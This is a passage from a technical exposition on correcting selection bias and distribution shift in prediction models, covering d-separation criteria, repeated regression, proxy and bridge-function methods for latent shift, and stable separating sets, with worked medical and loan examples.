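Positivity now applies to combinations of X and Z. If the clinic turned away everyone without symptoms, the 20% rate that the formula needs for its average could not be estimated from the clinic's records.

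### Which variables to measure

Bareinboim and colleagues state the general condition as their Theorem 2. P(y | x) is recoverable if there is a set of variables that, together with X, d-separates Y from S, and if the analyst has measured this set both in the source, with X and Y, and in the population, with X. The parents of S are an obvious choice, because S is independent of everything else in the graph once its parents are known. (This fails if Y is itself a parent of S, since the population data would then have to include the outcome.)

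Such data may already exist. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* gives the example of James Heckman's work on women's wages in the 1970s. Wages were available only for women who had a job, but number of children, household assets, education, work experience and husband's wage were also recorded for women without one. If these variables account for every link between having a job and the wage a woman could earn, the formula applies. Heckman's model allowed for a hidden link, so it needed assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

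The analyst does not always have to measure what drives selection. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' graphs, S has two parents, W₁ and W₂, and W₁ is unavailable. This leaves the path

S ← W₁ → T₁ → X ← Z₃ → Y.

X is a collider on this path, so conditioning on X opens the path. Z₃ has no direct connection with selection, but it is the middle of a fork on the path, so conditioning on it blocks the path again. Measuring W₂ and Z₃ is therefore enough, while measuring W₂, Z₁ and Z₂ is not, because neither Z₁ nor Z₂ lies on this path.

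The earlier survey of private tutoring has a similar structure. Family income affects who responds, but if income is missing, the analyst can instead use a record of which pupils struggle with the subject. The analyst then needs that record, and the hours of tutoring, for a representative group of pupils.

Twenty candidate variables form more than a million possible sets, and a larger set is not always better, because conditioning on a collider can open a path. Bareinboim and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that the analyst needs to test only one set. It contains every candidate that appears in both datasets and is an ancestor of X, Y or S, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from the candidate to one of these variables. If this set and X together d-separate Y from S, the analyst can use it. Otherwise, no other set of candidates will work.

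Bareinboim and colleagues prove this in two steps. First, a set that works still works after its non-ancestors are removed. Second, among the ancestors, d-separation is equivalent to a simpler kind of separation in a graph that joins any two causes of the same variable with a line and ignores the direction of all arrows. A set separates Y from S in this graph if every route between them passes through the set. Adding variables to the set cannot open a new route, so if any set of ancestors works, the full set does too.

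The full set is rarely the most practical one, because the analyst has to collect data on every variable in it. Algorithms can find smaller sets that also work.

Suppose a suitable set exists in the source data, but the population data lack one of its variables. The analyst might try to recover the missing distribution P(z | x) by applying the same formula again with another variable. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that repeating the formula this way, however many times, never recovers P(y | x) in a case that Theorem 2 does not already cover. They do not prove that every other method fails, so the condition in Theorem 2 is sufficient but may not be necessary.

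Other combinations of data can also work. If Z separates both X and Y from S, the analyst needs only the distribution of Z in the population:

P(x, y) = Σ_z P(x, y | z, S = 1) P(z).

For example, if age and region alone determine who answers a survey, census figures for age and region are enough, and nobody has to measure X outside the survey. If the population data include Y but not all of X, the analyst may be able to recover P(x | y) instead and then apply Bayes' rule. An investigator who selected patients by diagnosis could do this with a disease registry.

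### The loan example and repeated regression

*Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information* (Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues, 2023) studies privileged information, which means variables that are available in training but not when the model is in use. In one example, a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will default on a loan (Y) from the applicant's digital record (X). It decides whether to issue the loan (S) by combining the prediction of an existing model, which uses only the record, with the advice of an expert (Z). The expert knows things about applicants that the record omits, so the advice helps predict default even among applicants with identical records. The bank finds out whether someone defaults only if it issues the loan. It wants its new model to use only the record because experts are expensive.

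Take 1,000 applicants with the same record:

| | Expert approves | Expert has doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Loans issued | 450 | 50 |
| Defaults | 18 | 15 |
| Default rate | 4% | 30% |

Of the 500 loans issued, 33 end in default, so a model trained on these loans would predict a risk of 6.6%. This is too low for a typical applicant, because the expert has screened out many of the riskiest applicants. But default is independent of the bank's decision given the record and the expert's advice.

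Boeken and colleagues' method, repeated regression, has three steps:

1. Use the issued loans to fit a model that predicts default from the record and the advice. In the example it gives 4% and 30%.
2. Apply this model to all the applicants, including the rejected ones. Half of them get a predicted risk of 4% and half get 30%.
3. Fit a second model that predicts these numbers from the record alone. For this record it gives their average, 17%.

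In symbols, the method uses

E[Y | X] = E[ E[Y | X, Z, S = 1] | X ].

This is the earlier formula written with averages. This form is useful when Z is continuous or consists of many variables, because P(z | x) is then hard to estimate and the second regression averages over Z without it. Any standard regression software can fit both models, but the confidence intervals it reports for the second are generally invalid because it treats predicted outcomes as observed ones.

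The bank could instead train on the issued loans alone and weight each one by 1 / P(S = 1 | x, z). The 18 defaults count as 18 / 0.9 = 20 and the other 15 as 15 / 0.1 = 150, for a total of 170 defaults among 1,000 applicants, or 17%. These are importance weights that depend on Z as well as X. The 50 loans that went against the expert's advice carry half the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on them.

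A doubly robust version uses the weighted loans to correct errors in the repeated regression, so only the weights or the regression must be accurate, as in Ulichney and Coston's method. If the first model wrongly gave 20% instead of 30%, repeated regression would predict 12%. The weighted default rate among the issued loans is 17%, so the correction adds 5 percentage points.

Medical decisions can have the same structure. When doctors decide whether to order a CT scan, they may consider pale skin, slurred speech or pain, none of which appears in the electronic record. While the hospital collects training data, doctors could write down everything that influences this decision. If they did, the hospital could later use a model that takes only the electronic record as input. Writing down these influences would also address the weakness in Ulichney and Coston's study of BNP tests, where the inputs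 omitted the signs that had led doctors to order the test.

### Where no outcomes exist

Boeken and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data. They listed 550 graphs in which X and Z together separate Y from S but X alone does not, and generated 50 datasets from each, with randomly drawn nonlinear relationships. If X affected selection, there was usually a range of X for which the source contained no outcomes at all. The table shows the average squared error in the population, with estimated weights:

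| Method | All graphs | X affects S, inside the observed range | X affects S, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated regression | 2.01 | 1.46 | 2.89 |
| Weighted regression | 4.18 | 1.27 | 10.81 |
| Doubly robust regression | 4.51 | 1.24 | 12.34 |

Across all graphs, a model with no correction had an error of 3.11, so weighting increased the error on average. Inside the observed range, both methods that use weights were slightly better than repeated regression. Their poor overall results come from the inputs without outcomes, where there are no data to weight and the fitted curve only extrapolates. Boeken and colleagues suspect that large weights near the edge of the observed range send the curve in the wrong direction there.

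Repeated regression can use Z there because the unlabelled data still contain it. In one example, Y rises and falls in waves as X increases, but it is a linear function of X and Z together. A model fitted to 123 of the 400 outcomes learned that function well enough to predict Y elsewhere. Positivity fails in that range, so the method succeeds only if the relation between X, Z and Y stays the same beyond the labelled data, which no causal graph guarantees.

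The size of the gap also depends on the type of model. The results above are for splines, flexible curves that can rise or fall steeply beyond the last observation. With regression trees, whose predictions level off there, repeated regression still had the lowest error, but all the methods, including no correction, had errors between 1.38 and 1.54.

An analyst who has only selected outcomes may not be able to tell which method is best. In the example with waves, the uncorrected model had a lower error than repeated regression on held-out selected data (7.6 against 8.1) but a higher error in the population (24.1 against 8.8). Weighting the held-out cases does not reliably fix this. In the large simulation, repeated regression ranked last on the weighted test, presumably because the weighted data also contained no cases from the range without outcomes. Boeken and colleagues therefore advise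 evaluating models on a random sample of the population, with outcomes, where possible.

### Models that change their own data

A warning system can change the outcomes it predicts. If a hospital's model identifies patients at high risk and doctors treat them successfully, the next dataset will show these patients doing well. A model retrained on that dataset will rate them as low risk, and the doctors may stop treating them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) simulate this cycle in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*. About half of the cases end badly before the system is introduced and about 3% afterwards. When a retrained model replaces the original, the figure returns to about half.

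Let the domain indicator D record whether doctors see the predictions. If D affects the outcome only through the treatment A, and nothing else influences both treatment and outcome, X and A together separate Y from D. Repeated regression then estimates the risk that patients would face without the system:

1. Fit a model of the outcome given X and A, using data from when the system was on.
2. Predict the outcomes for patients with the treatments they would receive if it were off.
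3. Fit a model that predicts these numbers from X.

The second step requires data on what doctors would do in circumstances that do not exist, which Boeken and colleagues suggest collecting by asking the doctors. While the system is running, a doctor can write down a treatment plan before seeing the prediction. To evaluate a system before introducing it, one doctor can see the prediction and state a plan, while another who has not seen it treats the patient. If something else influences both treatment and outcome, such as a symptom that the model does not use, the hospital has to record that too.

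For the class of models in the paper, and given positivity, these data determine the risk if and only if the separation holds. The same approach corrects for selection into the training data if the recorded variables separate Y from both S and D.

The simulation violates positivity. Everyone above the warning threshold gets the treatment, so the data from the running system contain no untreated high-risk cases. The estimate of risk without treatment for high-risk cases therefore relies on extrapolating a curve fitted to low-risk cases. A hospital where doctors sometimes disregard warnings would have better data for this estimate.

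### From prediction to causal effects

The bank might also ask how the default rate would change if people's incomes changed. This is a causal question, and the default rate among people who already have high incomes does not answer it. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) gives an example in which financial literacy, which the bank does not observe, influences both income and default. Financial literacy influences income only through a person's job, so the analyst can remove the confounding by adjusting for the job.

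Estimating the causal effect of income on default differs from predicting default in how it averages over jobs. Suppose that 5% of high earners with secure jobs default, compared with 15% of those with insecure jobs. Prediction weights these rates by P(z | x), the distribution of job security among people with the same income, so if 90% of high earners have secure jobs, the right prediction for a high earner is 6%. The causal effect uses P(z), the distribution in the whole population. If only 60% of the population have secure jobs, giving everyone a high income without changing their jobs would result in a default rate of 9%. If income also affects a variable that drives selection, such as spending, the analyst first averages the default rates over that variable given income and job.

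Bareinboim and colleagues gave a criterion for correcting selection and confounding together. *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*, by Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, later gave necessary and sufficient graphical conditions for correcting both by adjustment.

Hafer and Marx also tested what happens when a variable is missing from the analysis. If it influenced only selection, their estimates remained accurate but in some cases needed more data. The graph implies this accuracy because such a variable opens no path to the outcome. If the missing variable influenced both selection and the outcome, the estimates were biased, but still better than an ordinary regression on the selected sample. In general, though, correcting for only one of two drivers of selection can increase the error if they distort the outcome rate in opposite directions.

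### What to collect, and what the data cannot test

For prediction, the analyst generally needs source data with X, Y and Z for the same units, and target data with X and Z for the same units. Two separate target surveys, one of X and one of Z, are usually not enough, because P(z | x) describes how the two go together. (Hafer and Marx note that some linear estimates of causal effects need only the average of Z.)

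A bank that records its experts' advice already has these data, since it knows X and Z for the applicants it rejected. It can also estimate the chance of approval, which the weighted method requires. If the target data come from a separate survey, the analyst cannot calculate the chance of selection, but can still estimate the weights with a classifier. The procedure is the same as under covariate shift, except that the classifier uses Z as well as X.

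Collecting Z may be much easier than collecting outcomes. Boeken and colleagues discuss a Caracas hospital's records of women who had a biopsy or similar examination for cervical cancer. Some of these women may have come because of symptoms, so the records may overstate the risk for women in general. A questionnaire about symptoms and medical history, sent to a random sample of women, would supply the missing distribution of Z without any more biopsies.

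These data cannot show whether Y is independent of S given X and Z. Testing this would require comparing the outcomes of selected and unselected units with the same X and Z, but the unselected units have no recorded outcomes. In the infection example, suppose the clinic has tested 100 of the age group's 1,000 members. Of those tested, 25 had no symptoms, and five of these 25 were infected. If infection is equally common among the 725 untested people without symptoms, the population rate is 30%, as calculated above. But the people without symptoms who were tested may have come because someone in their household was ill. If only 4% of the untested people without symptoms are infected, the population rate is about 18%. The clinic's records and the symptom survey would be the same in both cases.

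In the graph, illness in the household is a common cause of testing and infection. It adds the path Y ← household → S, which neither age nor symptoms block. The clinic and the survey could both ask about it, but some drivers of selection cannot be recorded, and the analyst has at best a proxy for them. Drawing the graph can help the analyst think of such variables, but the only direct check is to observe outcomes that selection normally hides. The clinic could test a random sample of people who had not come forward, and the bank could issue a few loans at random.

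## When the cause of the shift is hidden

One hospital may serve a richer area than another, but few hospitals record patients' incomes. Income can affect both what a hospital measures and how its patients fare. *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies* (Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce latent shift, in which a hidden variable U affects both X and Y, and P(U) differs between source and target, but the distribution of everything else given U stays the same.

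The graph has the arrows D → U, U → X, U → Y and X → Y. P(Y | X) may change because conditioning on X leaves the path D → U → Y open, and P(X | Y) may change because conditioning on Y leaves D → U → X open. If U affected Y only through X, this would be covariate shift, and if U affected X only through Y, it would be label shift.

Suppose that X records whether a patient arrives with a fever and Y whether a serious complication follows. Patients on low incomes come to hospital later, so 80% of them have a fever, compared with 20% of the others. They also have more complications:

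| | Risk with a fever | Risk without a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 60% | 30% |
| Other patients | 20% | 10% |

Low-income patients make up 20% of the source and 50% of the target. The hospitals see only the averages over both groups:

| | Risk with a fever | Risk without a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 40% | 11% |
| Target | 52% | 14% |
| Target, if the analyst assumes covariate shift | 40% | 11% |
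| Target, if the analyst assumes label shift | 84% | 50% |

The label-shift correction does more harm than no correction. The share of patients with a fever rises from 32% to 50%, and the method attributes the whole rise to complications. It estimates that 67% of target patients have a complication, but 33% do.

The problem arises only because a patient's income can't be known for certain from a fever. If it could be known from the inputs, P(Y | X) would already be the risk for the patient's income group, and the source model would need no correction.

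### If the source hospital recorded the groups

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, start with the easier case in which the source data include U and the target data do not. This can happen when researchers collect sensitive details for training that nobody will have when the model is in use. Bayes' rule then gives

P_target(y | x) ∝ Σ_u P(y | x, u) P_source(u | x) × P_target(u) / P_source(u).

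Only the last ratio involves the target, and the analyst can find it with the label-shift calculation, using U in place of Y. The share p of low-income patients must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 50%. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for low-income patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the others. Half of the source patients with a fever have low incomes, and weighting raises this to four-fifths. The risk with a fever is therefore 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%, which is the correct value. For a third hospital, the analyst would need only its share of patients with a fever and would not have to retrain the model.

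### Recovering the groups from a proxy and a concept

If nobody recorded U, the analyst needs other information. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use two extra variables, both available only in the source. The proxy W is a noisy measurement of U, such as whether the patient lives in a deprived area. The concept variable C is a summary that carries the whole effect of X on Y within each group, such as a physician's note that the patient has an infection. U has an arrow to each of W, X, C and Y, and the remaining arrows form the chain X → C → Y. The graph implies two independences:

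- W is independent of X, C and Y given U.
- Y is independent of X and W given U and C.

To continue the example, suppose that the physician noted an infection in 3,600 of 10,000 source patients:

| | Deprived area | Other area |
|---|---|---|
| Fever: patients | 1,200 | 1,040 |
| Fever: complications | 744 | 440 |
| No fever: patients | 380 | 980 |
| No fever: complications | 138 | 302 |

Each number mixes the two income groups, but the second independence means that each group has the same risk in all four cells. If one group's risk is 30%, subtracting 30% of the patients from the complications in every cell removes that group. This leaves 384 and 128 for patients with a fever, and 24 and 8 for those without. The first independence means that fever and area are unrelated within the remaining group, so both rows must split between the areas in the same ratio. They do, at 3 to 1, so 75% of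 this group live in deprived areas.

Subtracting 70% instead leaves both rows split 1 to 3, and no other percentage makes the rows match. The analyst has now found the two groups' risks, 30% and 70%, and the share of each group that lives in deprived areas, without knowing anyone's income. With more categories, the same search becomes an eigenvalue problem. If A is the matrix of proportions for all patients with a given concept value and B is the matrix for those who also have the outcome, the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are the groups' risks and its eigenvectors give P(W | U).

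The rest is a series of linear equations:

1. Half of all source patients with a fever live in deprived areas. The share p of them with low incomes satisfies 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 50%. The same calculation for patients without a fever completes P(U | X).
2. Similar equations turn the complication rates by fever and area into rates by fever and income, which gives P(Y | X, U).
3. The share of target patients with a fever determines the new size of each group, and the formula above gives the risk of 52%.

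The analyst cannot tell from this which group has low incomes. The formula adds up the groups, so their names do not matter.

The method needs W and X to have at least as many categories as U, and the matrices must satisfy rank conditions like the one for label shift. The groups must also differ in their risk at a given value of C, because otherwise the two tables of counts would be proportional and the method could not separate the groups. Positivity must hold for U, so every group in the target must also appear in the source. Kusner and colleagues show that the method also works when the chain runs the other way, Y → C → X, because the proof does not depend on the order.

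Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which one group's share rose from 10% in the source to 90% in the target. With discrete data, the root-mean-square error of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.194 without correction to 0.056. With continuous data they replaced the matrices with a neural network that has the structure of the graph built in. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing scores 0.5:

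| Method | Score in the target |
|---|---|
| Source model, no correction | 0.686 |
| Covariate-shift weights | 0.327 |
| Label-shift weights, with the true outcome frequencies | 0.685 |
| Latent-shift method | 0.813 |
| The same kind of network without the graph's structure | 0.673 |
| Correction with U known in the source | 0.917 |
| Model trained on target outcomes | 0.919 |

The network without the graph's structure showed no improvement, so the improvement depended on the two independences. The remaining gap between 0.813 and 0.917 comes from having to infer U. A version closer to the eigenvalue calculation did worse than no correction when the proxy was very noisy.

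Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, do not use the concept variable C. In the example, 50% of source patients with a fever and 28% of those without live in deprived areas. Without C, these figures are consistent with the true groups, but also with a hidden group made up of exactly the patients with a fever. Prashant and colleagues rule out such alternatives by assuming that every group has some inputs for which the probability of membership is at least η, where η is above one half. For instance, if everyone with a certain rare symptom had a low income, the share of these patients living in deprived areas would directly give the proxy's rate in the low-income group, 75%.

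They prove that the error in the recovered groups is at most of the order of (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This is zero when η = 1 and 0.125 when η = 0.9. At η = 0.6 it is 2, which is too large to constrain a probability. Fever alone would not meet the condition, because only half of the source patients with a fever have low incomes. Adding inputs raises η towards 1, but the proof requires each new input to add at least a fixed amount of information about U, and much of a long medical record repeats what earlier entries show.

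### Bridge functions

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid recovering the groups at all. They look for a bridge function h(w, c), which assigns a number to each combination of proxy and concept so that its average reproduces the source risks:

E_source[Y | c, x] = Σ_w h(w, c) P_source(w | c, x).

For the patients with an infection in the table above, this means

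1,200 h(deprived) + 1,040 h(other) = 1,184
380 h(deprived) + 980 h(other) = 440,

where the right-hand sides are the total complications with and without a fever. The solution is 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging these numbers within the low-income group gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, which is that group's true risk, and the other group's average is 30%. The bridge reproduces both risks, although the analyst never calculated either. Since the groups' risks and P(W | U) are the same in the target, the bridge is valid there too:

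E_target[Y | x] = Σ h(w, c) P_target(w, c | x),

where the sum runs over all combinations of w and c. For target patients with a fever, the numbers are:

| | Deprived area, infection | Other area, infection | Deprived area, no infection | Other area, no infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge value | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| Share of patients | 51% | 25% | 14% | 10% |

The weighted sum is again 52%. One bridge value is negative, which is allowed because these numbers are not probabilities.

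The method of the previous section does not work here because it needs variables that block every path between Y and D, and W does not block D → U → Y. Among patients in deprived areas, the target has a larger share of low-income patients than the source, so their complication rate is higher in the target. Taking the complication rate in each of the four cells at the source and averaging those rates over the target ignores this difference and gives 45%.

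The bridge method works whether U is discrete or continuous, and the analyst does not need to know how many values U has. But the analyst must observe X, W and C in the target. The inputs must also vary enough with U to satisfy a completeness condition like the one for shadow variables.

On the simulated data from the earlier paper, the method's performance stayed nearly constant as the hidden group's share of the target rose from 10% to 90%. Tsai and colleagues also used dSprites, a set of 64 × 64 images of simple shapes, with the shape's rotation as the hidden variable. The error stayed close to that of a model trained on target outcomes.

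### Several source hospitals

Concept variables are often unavailable. Tsai and colleagues show that several labelled source domains can take their place if the hidden variable is distributed differently in each. The bridge then depends on the proxy and the inputs, and must reproduce the risk in every source at once:

E_r[Y | x] = Σ_w m(w, x) P_r(w | x) for every source r.

At the first hospital, half of the patients with a fever live in deprived areas and 40% have complications. Suppose that at a second hospital the figures are 35% and 28%. The two equations give bridge values of 0.8 for deprived areas and 0 for the rest. In the target, 65% of the patients with a fever live in deprived areas, so the risk is 0.8 × 65% = 52%. With two groups, the method is the same as plotting the risk against the share of patients in deprived areas, drawing a straight line through the two source hospitals,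 and reading off the risk at the target's share.

One hospital would give only one equation for two unknowns. In general, the analyst needs at least as many source domains as U has values, a proxy with at least as many categories, and enough variety among the sources for the equations to be independent. If U is continuous, no finite number of sources is always enough. Tsai and colleagues construct an effect of U on the outcome that averages to zero in every source but not in the target.

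The target data must contain X and W but not C. In three simulated tasks, each with three sources, the areas under the ROC curve were:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all sources together | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Best other adaptation method | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Bridge method | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Model trained on target outcomes | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

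Tsai and colleagues tried both versions on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. The task was to predict whether a radiologist had found nothing abnormal, and the shift changed how this outcome related to the patient's sex. Age served as the proxy and the radiologist's report as the concept. The version with concepts recovered much of the performance of a model trained on target outcomes. But the outcomes came from the reports, so an analyst with the target reports could probably have labelled the target X-rays directly.

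The version with several sources did not beat methods that used source data alone. It had only two sources, and they were similar: the hidden variable equaled 1 for 10% of cases in one and 20% in the other. When two points are that close together, a little noise in either can greatly change the slope of the line through them.

### When the proxy cannot tell some groups apart

A proxy may have the same distribution for different values of U. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of an expert who inspects drones from several manufacturers and gives the same grade to some whose quality differs. They call a set of such hidden values a latent equivalent class. For example, if the proxy for income is whether someone lives in a deprived area, and low and middle earners are equally likely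 to live in one, the two groups form one class.

Because completeness fails in this case, many bridge functions fit the source data. Rahiminasab and colleagues prove that they all give the same prediction for the target if the source domains mix the classes in sufficiently different proportions. The analyst then needs source domains that vary enough to separate the classes, but they don't have to cover every value of U.

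The prediction is correct only if the differences that matter for Y are between classes, not within them. Suppose one class contains both low and middle earners, who are equally common among patients with a fever at every source hospital. If the risk with a fever is 60% for low earners and 40% for middle earners, the class's average risk is 50%. If the target has low earners but no middle earners, the class's risk there is 60%, and the change may not show up in the proxy or the inputs. Rahiminasab and colleagues list differences within a class as a failure case and suggest an indirect check. If a better proxy or more varied sources fail to improve target predictions, the proxy may be missing something that matters for Y. When there are only as many sources as classes, the source equations have a solution whatever the risks within each class, so the fit to the source data can't reveal the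 problem.

Their method, PQAL, is for situations in which each proxy measurement costs money or an expert's time. It starts with a bridge fitted to the sources, then repeatedly asks for the proxy in the cases where its expected value is most uncertain. It also uses a small number of target outcomes to adjust the bridge. They tested it on two simulated datasets, dSprites, a trial with premature infants (IHDP) and US census survey records (Folktables). In the last two, the inputs and the division into domains are real, but U, W and Y are artificial. The mean squared errors under the largest shift were:

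| Dataset | A few target outcomes only | Tsai and colleagues | PQAL | All target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| dSprites | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| IHDP | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Folktables | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

With the smallest shift, one of the simpler methods did slightly better on three of the five datasets. The method of Prashant and colleagues, which requires a discrete proxy, had an error of 0.473 on the second dataset.

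These results are a weak test of the theorem because, in all five datasets, the proxy does not distinguish some values of U that affect the outcome differently. The Folktables proxy, for instance, is a cosine wave in U plus noise. Over whole cycles, the values 0.2 and 0.8 give the same signal but push the outcome in opposite directions. PQAL's advantage may therefore come in large part from the target outcomes, which the method of Tsai and colleagues does not use.

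### Transferring a causal effect

*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses several sources to estimate what would happen in the target if someone set X to a given value. The only target data this requires is the proxy, because a causal effect, unlike a prediction, averages over U in the whole population. In the fever example, half of all target patients live in deprived areas. If every patient had a fever, 0.8 × 50% = 40% would have complications, compared with 52% of the patients who actually have a fever.

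They applied the method to hotel searches on Expedia, to estimate how often users click on a hotel at the top of the list. The hidden cause was hotel quality, since better hotels may both rank higher and be more attractive to users. Price served as a proxy for quality. Each hotel was a domain, with 25 as sources and 18 as targets. Expedia had ordered the hotels at random for some searches, which provided a nearly direct measurement of the effect. The method's average error was 0.044, slightly lower than the 0.051 from using the unadjusted source click rate and the 0.053 from treating price as if it were the hidden cause.

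In their simulations, the error grows with the condition number of the matrix P(W | E, x), where E is the source domain. This number measures how close the equations are to being redundant. The analyst can estimate it from the source data and treat a high value as a warning sign.

### Which assumptions can an analyst defend?

The analyst usually cannot test the two independences, because they are conditional on an unobserved variable, and has to justify them from knowledge of how the data arose. A proxy is easiest to defend if it has no influence on the inputs or the outcome. Prashant and colleagues give an example in which children take part in a social programme, socioeconomic status is hidden, and family income is one of the proxies. If income determines who is eligible for the programme, there is an arrow from W to X and the method's first independence fails. Living in a deprived area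 has a similar weakness as a proxy if it means a longer journey to the hospital.

A concept variable has to contain everything in X that is relevant to Y within each group. A physician's note rarely does, since the temperature chart may contain more information about the risk of complications than the word "infection". The assumption is more plausible if someone determined the outcome from the concept, as with the radiologists' reports, but then the concept is nearly as hard to obtain as the outcome.

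Latent shift also requires the hospitals to differ only in U. Suppose the domain also affects the proxy, because the target city's map of deprived areas covers half as many addresses, so each income group is half as likely to count as living in a deprived area. Among target patients with a fever, the share falls from 65% to 32.5%, and the bridge from the two source hospitals gives a risk of 26% instead of 52%. An analyst who had also recovered P(W | U) would notice the problem, because only 17.5% of the patients without a fever would live in deprived areas, fewer than in either income group at the source. A smaller change in the map might leave no such sign. The same objection applies to the hotel study, since some hotels charge more than others of the same quality.

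The methods differ in which of these changes they tolerate. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues never use the proxy in the target, so a new map there does no harm, but they infer the new group sizes from the target inputs, so thermometers that read high would look like an increase in poverty. The proofs for the bridge methods allow the domain to affect X directly, but require P(W | U) and the risk within each group to stay the same. An analyst who expects new equipment in the target should therefore prefer a bridge method, and one who expects the proxy's definition to change should prefer a method that uses the proxy only at the source.

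Asking a random sample of source patients about their incomes, where possible, would remove much of the guesswork. The analyst could estimate P(W | U) directly from the sample and check whether fever and area are unrelated among people with the same income.

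## Choosing inputs whose relation to the outcome is stable

The methods for hidden causes use data from one target to adapt a model to it. An analyst can instead look for inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere and use them to build a model that needs no adaptation. This requires no target data, so it can protect the model against shifts at hospitals that have not yet bought it.

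The analyst starts from a selection diagram, which is the causal graph with a domain indicator D that points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between source and target. A set of inputs that d-separates the outcome Y from D is called a separating set. The distribution of Y given those inputs is the same in both domains, so a model that uses only those inputs can be used in the target without change.

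### Causes and symptoms of skin cancer

Kostin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a model that predicts skin cancer. Its inputs are two causes, genetic predisposition and sun exposure, and two symptoms, MC and MT. The target population has a different skin tone, which changes how the disease shows in MC. Suppose that the two causes are also distributed differently in the target but that the mechanism of MT is the same. D then points to both causes and to MC, which leaves three kinds of path to check:

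- D → cause → Y is a chain, so the model has to include both causes to block it.
- D → MC ← Y has a collider at MC, so the model has to leave MC out.
- MT connects to D only through Y, so the model may include it or not.

Two sets pass: the two causes alone, and the two causes with MT.

A linear version of the example shows how much the choice matters. Y is the sum of the two causes plus noise, and each symptom is Y plus noise. Every noise term has a variance of 1. In the target, the shift adds t to each cause and to MC.

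| Inputs | Separating set? | Mean squared error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| One cause | no | 2 + t² |
| Both causes | yes | 1 |
| Both causes and MT | yes | 1/2 |
| All four | no | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The model with all four inputs in effect averages three estimates of Y: MC, MT and the sum of the causes. Each has an error variance of 1, so their average has an error variance of 1/3. In the target, MC is too high by t, which raises the prediction by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the squared error. The change in the causes adds no error, because Y rises with them.

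For shifts smaller than about 1.2, the model with all the inputs is still the best of the four. The first row shows that leaving inputs out does not always make a model safer, because a model that uses only one cause misses the rise in Y that comes from the other cause.

An analyst who does not know whether MT has shifted can use only the two causes as inputs. If MT is in fact stable, leaving it out doubles the error from 1/2 to 1. A few target outcomes may help the analyst decide whether to include MT, and Kostin and colleagues study how many are needed.

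### The largest separating set

If there are no hidden common causes and D does not point to Y, one separating set contains all the others. It includes every input except the children of Y that D points to and the descendants of those children. Kostin and colleagues give this rule as a formula and note that earlier papers call the set the stable blanket or the maximum invariant set.

The removed inputs cannot belong to any set that separates D from Y. If V is a child of Y and D points to V, then D → V ← Y has a collider at V, and conditioning on V or any of its descendants opens the path.

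To see that the remaining inputs block every path, follow a path from Y towards D. There are three ways to begin:

1. The path starts with a parent of Y. The set contains this parent, because a parent of Y cannot also be a descendant of Y. The arrow to Y points out of the parent, so it is not a collider and it blocks the path.
2. The path starts with a child of Y that is in the set. If the path leaves this child along an outgoing arrow, the child is the middle of a chain and blocks it. Otherwise the path goes on to another parent of the child. That parent is not D, since the rule would then have removed the child. It is not a removed input either, for the same reason. So it is in the set, and it blocks the path because its arrow to the child points outwards.
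3. The path starts with a removed child. Following the arrows from there leads only to other removed inputs and never to D, because no arrow points into D. The path must therefore turn round at a collider. The set contains neither this collider nor any of its descendants, so the path is blocked.

In the skin-cancer example, the rule removes only MC. If the inputs also included a dermatologist's rating that depends partly on MC, the rule would remove the rating too, even if dermatologists everywhere rate the same way.

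Given enough source data, the largest separating set predicts at least as well as any other, because adding inputs never makes an optimal predictor worse.

### When there is no single largest set

Hidden causes can leave the analyst with a choice. Suppose that a model predicts hospital admission from two inputs: how often a patient visits the doctor, and whether the patient takes sleeping pills. A hidden illness leads to both visits and admission, and insomnia, which nobody records, leads to both visits and pills. Clinics differ in how readily they prescribe the pills. The only path from D to the outcome is

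D → pills ← insomnia → visits ← illness → Y.

Pills and visits are both colliders, so the path is open only if the model uses both. A prescription is evidence that insomnia, rather than illness, explains the visits, and the strength of that evidence depends on the clinic's policy. Either input is a separating set by itself, but the two together are not.

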